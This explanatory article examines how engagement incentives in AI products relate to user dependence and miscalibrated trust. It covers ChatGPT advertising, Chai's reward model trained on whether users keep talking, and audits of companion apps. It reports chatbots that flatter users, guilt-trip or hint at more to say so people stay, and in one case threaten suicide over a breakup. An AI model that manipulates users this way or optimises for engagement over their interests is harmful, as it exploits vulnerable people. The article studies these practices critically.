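# Engagement incentives in AI products, long-run dependence and trust in AI

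## What engagement, dependence and calibrated trust mean

Engagement incentives are an AI company's commercial reasons for wanting people to use its products more, come back more often and bring more of their work and private concerns to them. They apply to general assistants such as ChatGPT and to companion apps, which are chatbots sold mainly for friendship, romance or role-play. Critics worry that these incentives shape products in ways that leave some people unable to do without an AI and poor at judging when to believe it. Many people are exposed to these incentives, since 49% of American adults used chatbots by June 2026, up from 33% two years earlier, according to the Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

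### One user over six months

In January, a hypothetical bookkeeper at a small firm asks a chatbot three or four questions a week, mostly about spreadsheet formulas. By March she uses it every day, and also asks how to word awkward emails and about a quarrel with her sister. In June it drafts her monthly client reports and sorts expenses into tax categories, and most evenings she talks to it about her day.

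Her engagement, meaning how much and how often she uses the product, has risen on any measure a company would choose, such as session length, messages sent or return visits. She also counts towards retention, the share of users still using a product a set time after they started, such as 30 days. Her delegation level, the share of her tasks that she hands to AI, rose from close to zero in January to perhaps a third in June. The company can measure engagement and retention from its logs, but not her delegation level, because it does not know what she still does without AI. The logs also don't show whether using the product benefits her.

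Reliance means acting on an AI's output or giving it a task, whether or not doing so is wise. Someone relies on a chatbot when she pastes one of its formulas into a spreadsheet. Overreliance is reliance where the output is wrong or worse than the available alternative. She overrelies on the chatbot if she follows its advice and records a client's van under the wrong heading when an accountant two desks away would have known the right one. Researchers often use a narrower definition. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions and underreliance as rejecting correct ones. The broader definition suits chatbots better because an email draft can contain no errors and still be worse than the one the user would have written.

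Dependence is a lasting state in which a person finds it hard to do without an AI, because of attachment, lost skill or lost alternatives. It becomes visible when the AI is unavailable. Suppose the service goes down for two days. If the bookkeeper complains but writes the reports herself, a little more slowly, she has high engagement and high reliance but shows little sign of dependence. If she can no longer remember how to build the report, or puts off answering her sister until the service returns, dependence is more likely, though a single outage cannot show that the state lasts.

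The product has also changed over those six months. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so someone at interaction 500 is dealing with a meaningfully different chatbot from the one at interaction 10. If the bookkeeper stopped using hers in June, she would give up a chatbot that her own messages had helped fit to her, and a rival product would not replace it on the first day.

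### Heavy use, attachment and lost skill

Heavy use can be deliberate and beneficial. If the chatbot saves the bookkeeper five hours a week and she checks what matters, her high message count reflects a good decision. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) offers some evidence for treating frequency of use and harm separately. The study surveyed 114 American adults a year after a five-week experiment and asked about problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of life. Only seven people (6.1%) scored above the midpoint of the scale. Problematic use correlated more strongly with how much people used AI for emotional purposes, such as managing their feelings (0.69), than with how often they used it (0.44).

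I would not be the right reading of those numbers to treat frequency as harmless, since 0.44 is a sizeable correlation.

 

[Correction: the sentence above should begin "It would not be".]

Some of the overlap between problematic and emotional use may come from the scale itself, because the original version counts turning to the system to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a symptom of problematic use. Suh and her co-authors also left out two of the original items, distress without access and failed attempts to cut down, which are the closest to dependence. The people who dropped out before the follow-up were more impulsive and more likely to report a mental-health condition than those who stayed, so 6.1% may be too low.

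Emotional dependence and dependence for skills need separate treatment. The bookkeeper who misses her evening conversations has formed an attachment, and she may keep feeling drawn to them after they have stopped giving her much pleasure, since people can want what they no longer enjoy. Someone may also feel nothing for the chatbot but have lost an ability by relying on it, like a bookkeeper who can no longer classify an expense. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) tested a questionnaire with six items on relationship dependence and six on instrumental dependence, scored separately. Among 386 Spanish users, the two scores were related but distinct. The relationship items include "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". The instrumental items include "Without it, I feel less confident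 when making decisions", in the English wording reprinted in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026).

Tran and colleagues say that dependency in this sense is not necessarily dysfunctional. Their sample cannot show how common such dependency is, because they admitted only people who used a model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one. A questionnaire like theirs also cannot detect lost skill, because someone may feel less confident without the chatbot but do the work just as well, or feel fully confident and do it badly. Detecting lost skill would require testing people without the AI.

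### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Most of the vocabulary of trust in machines comes from research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar automation. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They treat reliance as a behaviour. People's beliefs about a machine shape their attitude towards it, which shapes their intention to use it, but they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. Operators who doubt their own ability also tend to rely more on the automatic controller. The bookkeeper could therefore come to rely more on the chatbot with no change in her trust in it, because she has lost confidence in her own judgement.

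In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the main ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley's third term, abuse, puts some of the responsibility on designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance.

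Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the AI is on a given task. Trusting the AI more than that is overtrust, and trusting it less is distrust.

Suppose the chatbot is right 95% of the time on spreadsheet formulas and 60% of the time on unusual tax categories, and the bookkeeper accepts 90% of its answers on both. If we use her acceptance rate as a measure of her trust for now, her trust is well calibrated on formulas, where 90% is close to 95% and she accepts at most five wrong answers in 100. On tax categories, she trusts the chatbot too much. It gets 40 answers in 100 wrong and she rejects only ten, so she accepts 30 wrong answers even if every rejection is correct, and 36 on average if she rejects at random.

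Lee and See would describe her trust as low in functional specificity, because she trusts the whole system to the same degree whatever it is doing. Operators' trust can be more specific. In the experiments Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Trusting each function separately is harder with a chatbot, because it gives formulas and tax advice in the same window and in much the same confident prose.

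To be calibrated, she needs to expect the right error rates, one in 20 for formulas and two in five for tax, so that she can decide where to focus her checking. She doesn't need to accept exactly 95% of the formulas. If she couldn't tell good ones from bad, rejecting 5% at random would mostly discard correct answers, and she would do better to accept them all. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a further standard, appropriate reliance, which requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone can estimate the average error rate accurately and still fail to do this.

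### The measurement problem

The worked example took a shortcut common in research by inferring trust from how often people follow an AI's advice. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users agree with the AI. But people also follow advice because it is convenient, because checking takes effort, or because they had already reached the same answer. Researchers can rule out the last explanation by recording a person's own answer before showing the AI's, but convenience and effort are harder to rule out.

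*The Decision to Verify* describes an experiment in which people researching consumer products with an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer they received, even on hard tasks where accuracy was low. This behaviour is ambiguous, because they may have believed the answer or just wanted to finish. According to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), earlier experiments found that task complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on AI systems but not how much they trusted them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise cites work in which people took advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

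Outside the laboratory, software developers show clearly that rising use of AI does not imply rising trust. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a survey of more than 49,000 developers in which use of AI tools rose while trust fell. According to the breakdown in ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% used the tools or planned to, 47.1% used them daily, and more developers distrusted their accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%).

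Chat logs have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. Where the reply engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation, users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. This is a fair measure of visible scrutiny but a poor measure of private doubt, because the other users were counted as accepting the answer if they carried on without visibly objecting, even if they looked it up in another window. The data also exclude answers that received no reply. Checking was inconvenient too, since only 1.33% of the qualifying answers contained a written web address.

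Benk and Sokol's deeper objection is that calibration presupposes a known right answer. An expense has a correct tax category, but the bookkeeper's quarrel with her sister has no such answer. Her idea of a good outcome may also shift as she talks to the chatbot, which changes the standard for judging its advice. Benk and Sokol therefore accept calibration for well-defined problems but reject it as a general framework. That seems right, and it means that percentages like those in the worked example have no equivalent for much of what people ask companions and advisers. Some factual claims within personal advice can still be checked, and calibration remains meaningful for those.

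### The causal chain

Critics of engagement incentives argue that the incentives shape how models and products behave, that this behaviour makes users dependent, that dependence leads to miscalibrated trust, and that miscalibrated trust leads to further use. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

1. From incentive to behaviour. A company that gains when people stay has a reason to train models and build features that keep them. Training uses a reward signal, a score that makes some responses more likely and others less likely. A reward model, which developers train to predict the score that people's reactions would give a response, can supply it. If people react well to agreement, the outcome may be sycophancy: agreeing with or praising a user where correction or doubt is called for. Fabes and colleagues list engagement metrics and retention goals among the outside forces that users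 cannot see, but theirs is a theoretical framework and does not test the link.

2. From behaviour to dependence. The product has to produce a lasting difficulty in doing without it, beyond what users would have developed anyway. Suh and colleagues found that people's motives for using AI predicted problematic use a year later, which suggests that some of the risk arrives with the user.

3. From dependence to miscalibrated trust. A bookkeeper who no longer classifies expenses has less knowledge with which to judge the chatbot's classifications, and a person who is attached to a chatbot has a reason not to look for its faults. Tran and colleagues found that people who scored higher on either kind of dependence also rated their chatbot as more trustworthy. They surveyed people once, so the trust may have come first.

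4. From miscalibrated trust to further use. Lee and See describe a loop in which people monitor highly trusted automation less, so that trust can keep growing through occasional faults. The loop is strongest where people lack ground-truth feedback, information from outside the conversation that shows whether an answer was right. Further use then adds to the company's gains and strengthens the original incentive. Trust is not the only route to more use, however, as the developers demonstrate.

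Dependence and overtrust can also arise without engagement incentives. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* trusted its navigation system too much, though nobody built that system to win return visits. Finding dependence or overtrust among chatbot users therefore does not establish that engagement incentives caused it. Establishing that requires a comparison, for example between versions of a model trained with and without user reactions, or between products whose makers earn money in different ways.

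## Why companies and workplaces push for more AI use, and the features that result

AI companies earn money in several ways, and the most profitable user behaviour is different for each. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, usage fees and advertising. The company's plans also include online shopping, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Conversations are also valuable as training data, although they don't bring in money directly. A company that maximised one of these would build a somewhat different product from a company that maximised another.

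### What each source of income rewards

A customer on a flat subscription pays the same however much she uses the product, but each extra message adds to the company's computing costs. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and used computing power that cost an estimated $9 billion or more, though some of that presumably went to training models rather than answering users.

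Suppose the bookkeeper pays $20 a month and each exchange costs the company one cent. The company keeps $17 a month if she makes 300 exchanges and $14 if she makes 600. Doubling her use therefore costs it $3 a month if nothing else changes, but renewals can make up the loss. If a tenth of subscribers like her cancel each month, they stay ten months on average and the company keeps $170 from each. If heavier use comes with a habit that cuts monthly cancellations to a twentieth, they stay 20 months and the company keeps $280, despite the higher monthly cost. The numbers are invented, but they show why return visits can matter more to a subscription business than time spent. A subscriber who asks one valuable question every morning is close to the ideal customer, while idle chat only adds to the company's costs if it doesn't affect renewal.

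This gives the company a good reason to make its product useful, since people cancel products that waste their time. But people are also less likely to cancel when they are attached to a product or have lost the skills it replaced, and the company's accounts look the same whatever the reason they stay.

Developers and businesses that connect their own software to a model usually pay for the amount of text it processes rather than a flat rate. As long as the price exceeds the computing cost, the AI company earns more when these customers hand over more work. This revenue depends little on human attention, since an agent that sorts thousands of invoices overnight can bring in more than a day of chat. But the customer's bill grows with use, which gives them a reason to cut waste that a flat-rate subscriber lacks.

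Advertising lets a company earn from free users, who otherwise only cost it money. Most ChatGPT campaigns use bids for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI, so a ten-minute conversation about which accounting package to buy is worth more than two hours about a quarrel with a sister. If advertisers paid for each view instead, the longest sessions would tend to earn the most. Charging for clicks or outcomes also makes knowledge of the user valuable, because it helps the company choose an ad she will act on. OpenAI's ad system can draw on her wider use of ChatGPT as well as the current conversation, depending on her country and settings. Time spent in the product still matters somewhat, since every extra conversation is another chance to show an ad.

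A company that takes a share of each sale made through an AI agent gains when users let the agent choose and pay, so it has a reason to seek permission to spend and then to seek purchases. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, point out that ChatGPT recommended products even before it carried ads. Users could rarely tell whether a suggestion came from their own history, ordinary search results or a commercial relationship. It would be hard to detect if an agent were steering users toward products that earn the company money, because there is often no single best product to compare the recommendation with, as when a bookkeeper asks for an accounting package.

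Companies get more training data when users talk to an AI more often, about more subjects and more candidly, so even a user who never pays or clicks on ads is worth keeping. They collect much of this data through default settings. ChatGPT saves chats unless users delete them or choose a temporary chat, and Meta offers no way to keep chats with its assistant out of training, as Joshi and colleagues document. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) counted five steps to stop the social network X from training on personal data.

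### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

ChatGPT went from no advertising to a global advertising business within a year. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced ad tests with American adults on the free plan and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. More expensive plans stayed ad-free. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It also kept the test ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics.

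By 31 August, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, from tens of thousands of advertisers in more than 40 countries. The number of countries had reached 89 by late October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). By then OpenAI was also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request, Schoon reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026). OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) gives an example in which a grocer's products appear while the user waits for an image. This format earns money from the user's attention without lengthening the conversation.

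Advertising revenue of $1 billion a year is still less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's more than a billion weekly users. OpenAI has told investors to expect $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to a source cited by Axios (2026). The same article cites a forecast by WPP Media, an advertising group, that all generative AI advertising worldwide will total $100 billion in 2030, so OpenAI would need the entire market to meet its target. Forecasts for investors tend to be optimistic, and even if ChatGPT doubled its October audience of 1.2 billion, $100 billion would require about $42 per weekly user per year. The company would have to show people many more ads or make far more from each one, and either would strengthen its interest in what users do and disclose.

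OpenAI selects ads separately from writing answers. Its ad system turns the context of a conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and uses them to find possible ads. A language model also interprets the chat and suggests candidates. The system then runs auctions (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). If this separation holds, a hot sauce maker cannot buy a mention inside a recipe. But the separation does not limit how OpenAI trains the main model for its own reasons, such as making it pleasant enough that users come back.

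Google is some way behind. It has tested ads in AI Mode, its conversational search feature, and in December 2026 its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was looking for an engineering director to develop ads for the Gemini app. Dosi (2026) first reported the job listing in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*. Horne (2026) added in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that the work involves using several messages from a chat to match a user with ads. Google later made the job title less explicit but left the advertising work in the description. The listing is good evidence that Google intends to put ads in Gemini, but it gives no launch date.

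### What OpenAI measures

In August 2025, five months before it announced advertising, OpenAI described how it measures success in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company said it puts less weight on time spent and clicks than on whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI reasoned that people who get real help will subscribe for the long term.

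*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that in 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that this was controversial among colleagues who judged their work by the quality of research demonstrations. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. That month it counted in favour of an update that OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users.

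In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. Four employees with access to the company's internal messages told the reporters that he said OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo of goals, including raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

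The memo does not contradict the August statement, because daily active users are counted by whether they open a product on a given day, regardless of how long they stay. OpenAI could reach its goal without longer sessions, either by attracting new users or by getting existing users to open ChatGPT on 5% more days, say 4.2 days a week instead of 4. But the August statement presented return visits as something the company pays attention to, and by October they counted directly toward a numerical goal with a deadline. Such a goal gives staff a reason to try anything that raises the number, whether or not it makes the product more useful.

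Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, repeated to reporters that people returning to a product shows it is useful, and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement". The argument is sound for many uses. A bookkeeper would not come back every morning for spreadsheet formulas that failed. But she would also come back if she had forgotten how to write them herself, so a high return rate could reflect either working formulas or a lost skill. OpenAI said in August that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, which suggests that it also considered its existing measures insufficient.

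ChatGPT carried no ads in October 2025, when the memo was written, so advertising revenue alone cannot explain the target. Competition and the need to justify a $500 billion valuation were already enough reason to seek more use. But companies do not always put more use first. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and some OpenAI employees worried about users who depended on their companions. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. By late 2025 it was preparing to allow erotic conversations for adults in ChatGPT.

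### Agents connected to personal accounts

Session length is an even weaker measure of a product that works while its user is elsewhere. OpenAI launched personal agents under the name Dots in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. *Fortune* reported that month that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta sells a rival, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA.

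An agent like this creates switching costs, meaning the time, money and trouble of moving to a competitor. Suppose the bookkeeper connects hers to her email, calendar, bank and accounting software. Reconnecting those accounts to a rival might take an afternoon. She would also have to teach the new agent which clients want their reports on a Friday, which invoices need a second look and how much it may spend without asking. She would have taught her current agent much of this through small corrections, and may never have written it down. The rival would also make mistakes that her current agent stopped making months ago, so she might stay with an agent she no longer thinks is the best.

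The number of connections to outside services is growing quickly. Google named 14 more outside partners for Gemini in September 2026, including Adobe and the credit bureau Experian, which brought the total to 27 in 42 days (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini gains 14 third-party apps including Experian and Adobe*). If every agent supported the same popular services, these connections could make switching agents easier because the user's data would stay with the outside companies, though the agent's memory of how the user likes things done is harder to move.

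Leaving an ordinary chatbot can already mean losing work. Joshi and colleagues cite a researcher who turned off ChatGPT's data-consent option and lost two years of work when the system deleted the history. They also imagine a company threatening to erase a user's stored memories unless she pays for an upgrade, but they have not seen this happen.

OpenAI has remarked that less time in the product can be a sign of success. That is true of agents, but it isn't very reassuring, because someone may spend five minutes a day with an agent that handles her correspondence, shopping and bills, and find it much harder to give up than a chatbot she talks to for an hour.

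### Pressure from employers, peers and familiar software

Some of the push to use AI comes from employers who earn nothing from engagement. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling staff that he now expected all of them to use AI reflexively. Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews, and teams that wanted more staff would first have to show why AI could not do the work. In August, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had given engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools and had fired some who had no good reason for not doing so.

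Employers like these want more output and may well get it. But use is easier to count than output, and once employers make rules about use, high use no longer reliably shows that workers find the tool worthwhile. If the bookkeeper's employer asks in her annual review how she uses AI, she has a reason to let the chatbot draft even the reports she writes faster herself. She then gets less practice at the work, while her employer sees high adoption and may buy more subscriptions.

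Fear of falling behind can have a similar effect without a formal rule. Lütke warned that anyone who opted out of learning to use AI would almost certainly stagnate. Colleagues can add to this fear without meaning to. Once most of an office uses AI to finish reports in a day, someone who takes three days looks slow, even if her reports contain fewer errors. In the Stack Overflow survey, developers' use of AI tools rose while their trust in them fell. Pressure could explain this, but it could equally be that developers found the tools convenient for work they could check, so the survey cannot show how much of the rise came from pressure.

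AI companies also try to attract customers by showing them that other people use their products. Joshi and colleagues found Replika advertising that millions had "already met their AI soulmates", though the smaller text below said only that 10 million people had joined. OpenAI has introduced a ChatGPT feature for finding friends who use it, which also gives the company information about who knows whom.

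Companies also add to the pressure to use AI by building it into software that people already use for other purposes. Over four months, Beignon and colleagues collected 90 examples of recent AI-related changes in 53 apps and programs that had previously existed without generative AI. The AI features often took the best position on the screen. In the note-taking program Notion, they filled nearly a third of the toolbar. Adobe Photoshop opened with a pop-up about generative AI, and when users closed it, a second message suggested the same feature. Snapchat pinned its AI assistant to the top of the conversation list, and users could not remove it. In WhatsApp, the search bar began to lead to Meta's assistant as well as to users' contacts.

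The researchers suggest that companies promote AI features to stimulate use, so they can justify a higher price, and to appear innovative. They also argue that putting AI buttons everywhere makes adopting AI seem unavoidable. They collected examples from their own software, their friends and a call on social media, so the collection cannot show how common these designs are, and they did not measure whether the designs increased use. The examples do show that a person can meet repeated prompts to use AI without ever choosing an AI product.

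### Features that prolong use

The simplest way for a chatbot to extend a conversation is to end each answer with a question. ChatGPT and Claude often close with a follow-up question or a suggested next step, and ChatGPT has also used teasers that promise more information if the user wants it. Joshi and colleagues compare this to infinite scrolling on social media.

The comparison works better for teasers than for questions. Asking about the size of a room improves advice on furniture, whereas a teaser withholds something the chatbot could have included in its answer. The user has to send another message to get it. Under a flat subscription, the company also pays to generate the extra answer, so a teaser makes commercial sense only if it helps bring people back or earns money in some other way.

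Companies use notifications and rewards to bring users back. Replika rewards users for logging in on consecutive days, and they can spend the rewards on their companion's clothes, appearance or room. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reviews research on another companion app, Nika AI, in which the companion writes a journal entry about its feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges. The paper also describes a precedent from dating platforms, some of which sent notifications with teasers such as "someone likes you" to draw people back or sell them a subscription. A companion app can go further, because its message can come from a character the user already knows and refer to their conversation the night before.

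Memory is the feature that most clearly benefits users, who no longer have to explain their job or family every time. The stored details also discourage them from switching, and companies can use those details to choose ads. Joshi and colleagues worry that a chatbot could also learn which kinds of persuasion work on a particular person and use them again. They present this as a risk rather than something they observed.

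Usage limits make sense for a company when messages cost it money and an interruption in the middle of something important is a good moment to sell a subscription. ChatGPT has counted down the exchanges left with its better model and invited the user to upgrade "to keep the conversation going". A company that wanted only to maximise time spent on its product would not interrupt people like this. Replika has made a more emotional sales pitch. It sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that turned out to require payment, and the companion suggested that they might upgrade together someday.

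A feature meant to reduce use can also encourage it. In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders that ask users during long sessions whether it is time for a break. Joshi and colleagues note that the button for continuing was large and black, while the other option was plain text reading "This was helpful", which does not make it clear that choosing it ends the session.

All these examples except the dating notifications and Nika AI's journal come from a taxonomy of 37 "dark patterns", designs that deceive or manipulate people against their own interests. Joshi and her co-authors started from existing lists of dark patterns on websites, in games and in social media, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. This method is good for finding possible problems, but it cannot measure how common they are. The categories are also broad. One example of pushing people to disclose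 more than they intended is a chatbot that asks for room dimensions after a question about furniture. The authors accept that many of the patterns can be harmless or welcome, and that some are unplanned results of how language models generate text.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Of these features, emotional replies to a goodbye have the strongest experimental evidence. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other collections. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to say they are leaving.

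The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, the language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none from Flourish, a wellness app.

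The widely quoted 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish, and the average across all six is 31%. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back. The audit did not include ChatGPT or any other general assistant.

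It does allow a rough comparison between business models. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and sold no premium extras at the time, unlike the other five. That fits the theory that commercial incentives shape the replies. But Flourish is a single app with a different purpose, and rates among the other five do not consistently match whether an app carried ads. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all did, yet two of them had the highest rates of the five and the third had the lowest. On some of these apps users also write the characters, so a possessive reply may partly reflect the personality that a user gave the companion.

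To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and his co-authors had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot they had built. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

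| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages (average) | Further seconds (average) | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving will hurt the companion | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Hint of something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

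All five tactics kept people talking for longer. The paper's "up to 14×" increase came from the hint, in which the chatbot said it wanted to tell the user one more thing before they went. That figure is for messages, and it is so large partly because people who received a neutral farewell wrote almost nothing. Measured in time, the increase was about 80 seconds.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, and in three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening. This is direct evidence that engagement can rise without any increase in enjoyment, at least for a minute or two.

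The last column matters most for a company's incentives. Guilt and restraint made people much more inclined to abandon the app, so a business that depends on renewals has a reason to avoid them. The hint kept people longest and did not detectably increase their intention to quit. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not need an established relationship. A company that tested replies and kept the best performer could end up using the hint without anyone intending to manipulate users.

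These experiments measured what happened in the ten minutes after paid participants said goodbye to a chatbot they had just started using. They did not test for dependence or measure whether anyone returned the next day, which is what a subscription business cares about most.

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared extracts from their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship uninvited. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker call these behaviours "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship for the product's benefit. They recruited participants from online communities and by approaching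 people who had posted about their companions, so unusually intense relationships may be overrepresented. It is also unclear from the interviews whether a company designed these messages or the model produced them because it had learned from stories in which lovers behave that way.

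## How training on user reactions teaches models to please

A company that trains a model on its users' reactions can end up with clingy or flattering replies that nobody on its staff designed. Users react constantly and for free when they write another message, ask for a different answer, press a thumbs-up button or come back the next morning, and the company logs these reactions. Developers can turn the logs into a reward signal instead of paying raters to judge replies. But a reaction only shows whether the user liked a reply. A bookkeeper, for example, may be as happy with a wrong tax category as with a right one until the tax office writes to her client.

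### How Chai rewarded replies that kept users talking

Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, published an unusually frank account of such a system in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers aimed to build chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention". They used GPT-J, a language model that is tiny by current standards, so the system is mostly of historical interest, but its steps are easy to follow.

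The researchers first trained GPT-J further on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversational data had made its replies bland. Then they labelled past replies automatically. In a conversation with $T$ replies, reply number $i$ received the label

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \le T-K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where 1 means engaging and $K$ is the number of further messages the user had to send for the reply to count. If the bookkeeper leaves after the sixth reply and $K$ is 2, the first four replies get a 1 and the last two get a 0. The labels are the same whether she left out of boredom or because dinner was ready.

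Next, the researchers trained a reward model to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it:

$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i, u_1,\dots,u_i, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Here $u$ stands for the user's messages and $r$ for the chatbot's replies. Finally, each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted $N$ replies, usually four, and the user saw only the one with the highest score:

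$$r_i = \underset{r \in \{r_i^1,\dots,r_i^N\}}{\arg\max}\; R(r)$$

This method, called best-of-N sampling, leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. The reward model just decides which draft the user sees.

Chai tested the system on live users, some with the reward model and some without. The paper's summary reports that conversations grew by up to 70% and that this "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. The detailed results don't support such a simple link. In a 30-day test, the researchers compared reward models trained on different labels, including one based on the button users press to get a replacement reply.

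| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a replacement | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Asking for a replacement reply is a sign of dissatisfaction, and avoiding dissatisfaction brought more people back than prolonging the chat did. This fits the goodbye experiments, in which guilt kept people talking but made them more inclined to quit the app. A company that cares about retention therefore has some reason to prefer signals of satisfaction to signals of time spent. The retention gains are relative, so if 10% of new users would otherwise have remained after 30 days, the best reward model would have kept about 13%.

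Irvine and colleagues also found that using ten times as much conversation data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times as large added only five. Users' reactions helped Chai more than a larger reward model did, which gives a company another reason to keep its users.

The paper has weaknesses as evidence. Chai was measuring its own product, and the published text still has an "X" in place of several numbers. More importantly, the researchers did not examine which kinds of reply their reward model scored highly. It may have given high scores to flattery, cliffhangers or simply better writing.

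### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

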